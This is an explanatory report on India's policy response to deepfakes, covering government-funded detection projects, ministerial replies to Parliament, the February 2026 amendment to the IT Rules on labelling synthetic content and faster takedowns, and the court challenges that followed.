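The full title of Saakshya (Hindi for "evidence") describes it as a "Multi-Agent, RAG-Enhanced Framework for Deepfake Detection and Governance". In a multi-agent system, several AI programs divide up a task. In RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, a language model looks up relevant material before it writes an answer. In one plausible design, some agents would examine a clip while others looked up known fakes or the rules that apply to it. "Governance" may refer to those rules, but the announcement does not explain the term.

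AI Vishleshak ("analyst") covers fake audio and video as well as forged handwritten signatures. Its title lists three intended properties: adversarial robustness (still working when someone has altered a file to fool it), explainability (giving reasons for its verdict) and domain generalisation (coping with material unlike its training data). Because a state forensic directorate is a partner, the likely users are examiners who may have to defend a finding in court, so a score of "92% fake" without reasons would not help them much.

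Existing detectors generalise poorly. Shaastra's *Believe it or not* (2026) reports that Rohit Kundu, a researcher at the University of California, Riverside, ran leading detectors on whole frames of AI-generated video and found that they still analysed only the faces. Such detectors would be poor at catching a fabricated video of a riot filmed from a distance.

IIT Kharagpur's project deals with cloned and synthetic voices. "Real-time" could mean that it warns someone during a call, which would suit phone scams, or that it quickly checks uploaded recordings. Audio was a sensible choice either way. *Audio Spoof Detection for Indian setting* (Singh, 2025) cites the head of the Deepfakes Analysis Unit, which examines suspected fakes, as saying that fake audio was a more urgent problem for Indian fact-checkers than fake video. Fake audio has fewer obvious flaws, and background noise, music and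 compression hide the ones it has.

None of the three project titles mentions provenance, which the call had asked for, though the teams may be working on it anyway. If they are not, all three projects depend on detecting traces of forgery in the content itself, and those traces change whenever the software for making fakes improves.

### Progress by summer 2026

The ministry's July 2026 statements name the three projects but, as reported, give no accuracy figures, trial results or release dates. IANS wrote that the two institutes had "developed" Saakshya, which could mean a working version exists. Ease My Prep describes the thirteen projects only as "approved". Its summary gives much firmer results for other parts of the mission, including that 237 projects received computing support and more than 2.6 million people completed an AI course.

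The first eight projects, chosen a year earlier, had reportedly made a little more progress. Watsoo's *How IndiaAI's New AI Solutions Will Make Tech More Trustworthy*, a technology vendor's blog post, reports that the mission's chief operating officer, Kavita Bhatia, expected four of the eight tools to go live on the mission's online portal by the end of 2025. The tools were meant for tasks such as reducing bias and assessing fairness. In March 2026 the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) still described responsible AI tools as "being developed".

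The deepfake projects had been running for less than ten months in July 2026, and MeitY's earlier video detector took more than two years, so it would be unfair to call the projects failures on this evidence. But they protected no one during the period of Prasada's replies.

The government has also set up an AI Safety Institute, which links universities, companies and government bodies in a hub-and-spoke network. Official descriptions from 2026 mention no deepfake detector developed by the institute itself.

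### The detector Prasada left out

MeitY began funding deepfake detection well before the IndiaAI Mission existed. The ministry described two projects in a status report it gave the Delhi High Court on 21 November 2024, when the court was hearing two petitions about deepfakes.

The speech project began in December 2021 and was due to finish in December 2024. It was meant to produce a system with a web interface that would classify a recording as genuine or fake, and speaker-verification software for testing such systems.

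The other project, on video and images, ran from January 2022 to March 2024 at the Hyderabad and Kolkata centres of C-DAC, the government's computing research organisation. C-DAC built a web portal and a desktop program called FakeCheck, which works without an internet connection. By November 2024 the portal was being tested with limited access, and C-DAC had given the tool to "select law enforcement agencies" to try out. The ministry did not name the agencies or say how well the tool worked.

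The project was titled "Design and Development of Software System for Detecting and Flagging Deepfake Videos and ...". In August 2024, four months after its funding ended, Sumitra Balmik asked in question No. 1332 whether the government had a mechanism "to flag" fake and AI-generated content. One of the project's aims was a portal where the public could submit media and flag it as fake or authentic, which is close to what she asked about. A prototype with few users would not have justified an unqualified yes, but it was far more relevant than the translation programme Prasada described instead. Iranna Kadadi asked in No. 538 about current measures against deepfakes. The answer also left out FakeCheck, although the ministry had told the court about it eight days earlier.

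There is little evidence of other official use. Storyboard18 quotes an unnamed source as saying that CERT-In was testing software that detects fake audio and video and would support prosecutions. It is unclear whether this was C-DAC's tool. The Department of Telecommunications, which is outside MeitY, has a web page on a Deepfake Detection System that can supposedly classify media "within seconds", but the page reads like a product brochure. The clearest account of police work with a detector comes from Shaastra, which reports that in Pune, the private start-up pi-labs worked with the Maharashtra police to detect videos that people had planted as false evidence or alibis.

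### The case for Indian tools, and its limits

The ministry argues that India needs its own tools because foreign ones do not reflect its conditions. *Government launches second round of EoI for Indian organisations*, a report on the second call, describes this argument as based on India's social, cultural, linguistic and economic diversity.

The case for local work is fairly strong for speech. Singh notes that research on fake audio covers Indian languages less well than English. In *Indic-CodecFake meets SATYAM*, Girish, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) built the first large benchmark for Indian-language speech faked with neural audio codecs, AI systems that compress and reconstruct speech. Their detector did significantly better than the leading existing ones, so local work does seem to offer some benefit.

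It is less convincing for video. Abhijeet Zilpelwar, the chief technology officer of pi-labs, told Shaastra that image and video generators already reproduce Indian settings accurately, because so much Indian material is publicly available for training. He had recently checked a fake video of a tiger dragging a man from a forest guesthouse, which had alarmed people near a reserve in Maharashtra. Above all, his company needs to keep its detector updated, so its staff collect new fakes, make their own and attack the detector to find weaknesses. A research grant pays for a tool once, and a detector that C-DAC finished in March 2024 would have predated the much more realistic video generators of 2025.

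Even an excellent detector would have done little for the woman in the earlier example, since she had a right to have the sexual video removed without proving it was fake. Detection matters more for clips like the fabricated riot, where the case for removal depends on the clip being false, and for police who need to prove forgery.

A platform could use a government-funded detector for those cases, but a research grant does not oblige it to. The institutes that receive the pillar's money must deliver what they proposed. Changing what platforms must do requires a rule change, which can work quickly. MeitY did not need a working detector to amend the rules in February 2026. The amendment cut the time for handling complaints about nudity or impersonation to two hours, according to SuperKalam (2026), another exam-preparation site.

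## Was existing law enough, as the replies said?

Existing law was only partly enough. When Prasada told the Rajya Sabha on 8 August 2025 that India's legal framework was "well-equipped", most harmful deepfakes were already unlawful and victims could demand their removal. But no rule required anyone to label AI-made content, and there was little evidence that platforms met their deadlines. Eleven weeks later, MeitY published draft rules on labelling. In February 2026 it made labels compulsory and cut the two most important deadlines by more than 90%.

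### The case for existing law

The ministry's main argument was that Indian law is technology-neutral, so cheating by personation is a crime whether the cheat uses an edited photo or a cloned voice. Such a law doesn't go out of date when new software appears, and the police don't have to prove that a video came from an AI model.

The ministry also wanted to leave room for innovation. The 27th report of the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology describes a "delicate balance" between protecting citizens and encouraging new uses of AI. Two government documents on AI governance took a similar position. The subcommittee's draft report of January 2025 said that existing offences could broadly be used against malicious synthetic media, but that technical means of tracing it were needed. The AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 favoured innovation over restraint and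 advised against a separate AI law for now.

These are good reasons not to pass an AI act, but weaker reasons to leave the IT Rules alone, since the government can amend those under powers it already has. Laws against fraud and obscenity also apply only to harmful content, so they don't help viewers judge whether a lawful clip is real. MeitY published its labelling draft before the November guidelines appeared, so the ministry evidently saw no conflict between going without an AI act and making new rules on deepfakes.

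### Warnings from a court case and two committees

The Delhi High Court was hearing two petitions about deepfakes in 2024, one from the lawyer Chaitanya Rohilla and one from the television journalist Rajat Sharma. MeitY set up a committee on deepfakes on 20 November and told the court about it the next day. The court wanted the committee to hear from platforms and victims, and to report within three months.

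Prasada answered Iranna Kadadi's question No. 538 on 29 November, nine days after the committee was formed. The committee was the obvious thing to mention in reply to the part about future frameworks, but Prasada left it out.

On the day MeitY reported to the court, a witness for the News Broadcasters and Digital Association described the problem to members of Parliament. His evidence, in Hindi, appears in *Review of Mechanism to Curb Fake News* (2025), the 22nd report of the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology. The passage doesn't name him, but from his account he was almost certainly Sharma. AI-made videos showed him selling diabetes medicine and discussing knee pain with the actor Amitabh Bachchan. Others showed well-known businessmen promoting an investment scheme. His sister-in-law asked him how to invest in it, and persisted after he told her the video was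 fake.

He said platforms ignored his letters or removed only two or three videos out of 15 or 20. Rule 3(2)(b) gave them 24 hours after a complaint about impersonation, though he believed they had 36 to 42 hours, and they missed even that longer deadline. Experts he hired traced most of the videos to Guatemala and the uploads to a third country, and he said the Indian police had no way to catch the people responsible.

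This is one man's account, without complaint records to check it against. Still, he was a famous broadcaster who could afford lawyers and investigators, and the existing rules clearly covered his videos. If those rules worked badly for him, they probably worked no better for most other people. His evidence suggests poor enforcement more than a missing offence, which fits Prasada's claim that the harms were "actionable" but not his claim that the framework was well-equipped.

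MeitY's committee gave the court a status report in March 2025. The committee reported support for compulsory disclosure of AI content and for labelling standards among the companies and others it had consulted. It also noted that "deepfake" had no uniform definition. The ministry therefore knew about the demand for labels almost five months before the August reply.

Two parliamentary committees soon asked for measures beyond existing law. Later in August 2025 the Home Affairs committee, in its 254th report, on cybercrime, recommended watermarks for photos and videos shared online. In its 22nd report, adopted on 9 September, the Communications and IT committee asked the government to explore compulsory labels for AI-made content and licences for the people who create it. Labels were much more practical than licences, because licensing would burden honest creators and scammers abroad would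 ignore it.

### MeitY's draft of October 2025

MeitY took up labelling but not licensing. Nishith Desai Associates' *Proposed Rules for AI-Generated Content Amid Deepfake Concerns* (2025), a law firm's analysis, dates the draft to 22 October and gives 6 November as the deadline for comments. The ministry said the draft would provide "a clear legal basis" for labelling, tracing and accountability, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. That is hard to reconcile with the August reply, because a framework already well-equipped for deepfakes would not have needed a new legal basis for accountability.

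The minister in charge, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told the Lok Sabha on 3 December 2025 that the country needed stronger rules against fake news and AI-made deepfakes. Nine days later, the government assured the Rajya Sabha that it already had a comprehensive framework for both, according to Storyboard18's *Government strengthens framework to combat fake news and deep fakes* (2025). Both statements can be true if "comprehensive" means only that every kind of case falls under some law. Members who had asked whether the law was adequate would reasonably have taken the word to mean that it was.

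### The amendment of February 2026

The final text is MeitY's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026*. The ministry published it in the official gazette on 10 February 2026, and it took effect on 20 February.

The amendment introduces the term "synthetically generated information" for audio, images or video artificially or algorithmically created or altered on a computer so that they appear real. The material must also show a person or event in a way that people are likely to mistake for the real thing. This covers a cloned voice or a fabricated video of a riot, but not an obvious cartoon. The definition does not mention AI, so it can also cover a convincing fake made by hand in ordinary editing software.

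There are three exceptions. The first covers routine or good-faith editing, such as colour correction or noise reduction, that doesn't materially change the meaning. The second covers ordinary documents, presentations, and teaching or research materials that don't amount to a false document. The third covers changes made only to improve things like accessibility or translation.

Services that let people make or share synthetic content must use technical measures to stop users from producing unlawful material. The rule lists sexual images made without consent, false documents, and clips that misrepresent a person or event in a way likely to deceive. It is not entirely clear whether a deceptive clip must also break some other law. All other synthetic content needs a prominent label or, for audio, a spoken or other audible notice at the start. Services must also embed permanent metadata where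 technically feasible, and must not let users remove it.

The metadata now has to identify the service that made the clip. Under the March 2024 advisory, the metadata was supposed to make it possible to identify a user who later changed the content. The new requirement is better for privacy but less useful for finding a scammer. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can also skip both the label and the metadata.

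Large social media platforms are meant to catch such clips. Before publishing anything, they must ask the user whether it is synthetic, check the answer by technical means, and label the content if it is. A platform that knowingly allows or promotes unlabelled synthetic content, or fails to act on it, fails its due diligence and risks losing its safe harbour. The rule requires only "reasonable and proportionate" checks, which is sensible given how poorly detectors perform on unfamiliar fakes.

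| Duty | Before | October 2025 draft | Since 20 February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Definition of synthetic content | None | Any "information" that reasonably appears authentic | Realistic audio, images and video of people or events, with exceptions |
| Labels from services that make it | Labels or metadata requested in an advisory | Visible or audible marker on 10% of the image or the first 10% of the audio | Prominent label of no fixed size, plus metadata where feasible |
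| User declarations on large platforms | None | Required, with checks | Required, with checks |
| Removal after a court order or government notice | 36 hours | No change | 3 hours |
| Removal after a complaint about sexual or impersonating images | 24 hours | No change | 2 hours |
| Complaints about most other prohibited content | 72 hours | No change | 36 hours |
| Other complaints | 15 days | No change | 7 days |
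| Automated search for exact copies of content removed on official orders | Large platforms must "endeavour" | No change | Large platforms must do it |
| Reminders to users about the rules | Once a year | No change | Every three months |

MeitY seems to have listened to its critics on labels. The draft definition could have covered a written article or a retouched holiday photo, and a label over a tenth of every picture would have been intrusive. The human rights group WITNESS (2025) was among those that proposed a different definition. But the new deadlines and the changed wording on automated searches were not in the draft, so the public had no chance to comment on them in the October consultation. These changes have caused most of the dispute since.

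The shorter deadline is an improvement for the woman in the earlier example, since a sexual video can spread widely in a day. But the gap over new uploads remains, because the now-compulsory search for exact copies still doesn't cover content removed after a victim's complaint.

### Free speech and the three-hour limit

The shorter deadlines cover all unlawful content, whether or not AI made it, as LexisNexis' *What has government laid down on AI labelling* (2026) points out. A government notice about an ordinary photograph or a written post therefore has the same three-hour limit as one about a deepfake.

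Critics expect platforms to remove too much. Singh (2026), in *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*, describes the worry that there is too little time for human review, so automated systems will take down parody, satire and political comment along with the fakes. The rules' incentives support this prediction. A platform risks losing safe harbour if it leaves unlawful content up, but under new rule 2(1B) it does not breach the conditions of safe harbour by removing content in compliance with the rules.

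Officials answer that 36 hours was too long once a clip had gone viral. They also point to safeguards. An earlier amendment, in force since 15 November 2025, was meant to make removal "transparent, proportionate and accountable", according to Digital India (2025), a government programme. Under the February text, officers who issue notices need written authorisation, and police officers who do so must be at least Deputy Inspectors General.

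The government's answer is persuasive for sexual images, where delay does lasting harm and the content is usually easy to recognise. It is much less persuasive for official notices about political speech. Making senior officials responsible for these notices may discourage careless ones, but it doesn't give platforms time to question a bad notice or give speakers a hearing.

Early figures suggest the critics had a point. *India's Opposition Party Takes Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court* (Sinha, 2026) reports that Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India under local law in the first half of 2026, up from 41,357 in the previous six months. Meta attributes the rise to automated detection of identical copies, not to more government orders. It has called the system an "unprecedented" technical effort that it is still refining. The total doesn't show how many items were deepfakes, and millions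 of copies could come from a fairly small number of originals.

### Challenges in court

At least two cases before the Delhi High Court now involve rule 4(4), the duty to search for copies. The legal news site LiveLaw (2026) has petitioned the court to restore two Instagram reels about Supreme Court proceedings, and the court issued notice on 19 November 2026. Six days later, an official of the Indian Youth Congress, the youth wing of the main opposition party, challenged the rule's constitutional validity (Thapliyal, 2026).

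The Youth Congress says in its petition that Meta blocked birthday greetings, wedding invitations and tributes featuring the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi. Sinha says Meta later restored some of this material. Meta opposed the petition on 3 December, and the court adjourned the case to 18 January 2027.

If the petition describes the posts correctly, they were not exact copies of anything unlawful, and rule 4(4) did not require Meta to block them. Meta's software would then be partly at fault, but so would the government, because it changed the rule so that platforms had to succeed rather than just try, and could lose safe harbour if they failed.

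Other challenges have moved slowly. On 11 September 2026, the Bombay High Court indefinitely adjourned petitions by Kunal Kamra and the senior lawyer Haresh Jagtiani against the Sahyog portal, according to Benwal's *Bombay High Court Adjourns Sine Die Petition Filed By Kunal Kamra* (2026). In October, a High Court held that natural justice requires telling affected users about takedown orders, although the rules do not require it, according to Hindustan Times' *In spotlight after HC ruling* (2026).

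### Further proposals and Prasada's 2026 replies

MeitY released another draft amendment on 30 March 2026, which would require platforms to comply with the ministry's advisories and directions to keep safe harbour. According to ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour*, platforms could previously contest advisories or delay acting on them without consequence. The proposal undercuts Chandrasekhar's claim that ignoring an advisory already meant losing safe harbour. SFLC.in (2026) asked the ministry to withdraw the draft entirely because of the risk to free speech. Comments closed on 14 April, and MeitY had apparently not brought the draft into force by early December.

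The Communications and IT committee presented its 27th report on the same day, 30 March. It recommended that the government speed up the draft amendments on AI and explore a comprehensive law against misuse of the technology, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Standing Committee Report Summary* (2026). The recommendation on the draft amendments was out of date, since the labelling amendment had been in force for more than five weeks. The committee had taken its last evidence on 27 January, before MeitY published the final text, and probably didn't update that part. The recommendation on a comprehensive law went beyond the ministry's position that India did not need a general AI law yet. By July the government was exploring a dedicated AI law, according to The Hitavada's *AI-Generated Deepfakes Eroding Social Trust*.

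Prasada's replies in the summer of 2026 were more specific than those of the previous two years. SuperKalam's summary of the official release from late July lists the new deadlines and a November 2025 standard procedure for handling intimate images shared without consent. Prasada also renewed his warning about losing safe harbour, which had faded from his replies in 2025.

A further reply to the Lok Sabha, reported on 6 August, said that the government had "strengthened" its framework to address harms from synthetic content. The New Indian Express' *Govt proposes three-hour deadline for takedown of unlawful AI content* (2026) and Singh's article wrongly treated the framework's three-hour takedown deadline as a proposal. The gazette shows that it had been law since 20 February. MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026), published on 26 February, corrected references to criminal statutes but did not change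 the deadlines.

IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* reported this correctly, and also that Prasada counted synthetic text among the threats from deepfakes. The October 2025 draft might have covered text, but the final definition covers only sound and images, so a fake news article written by AI needs no label.
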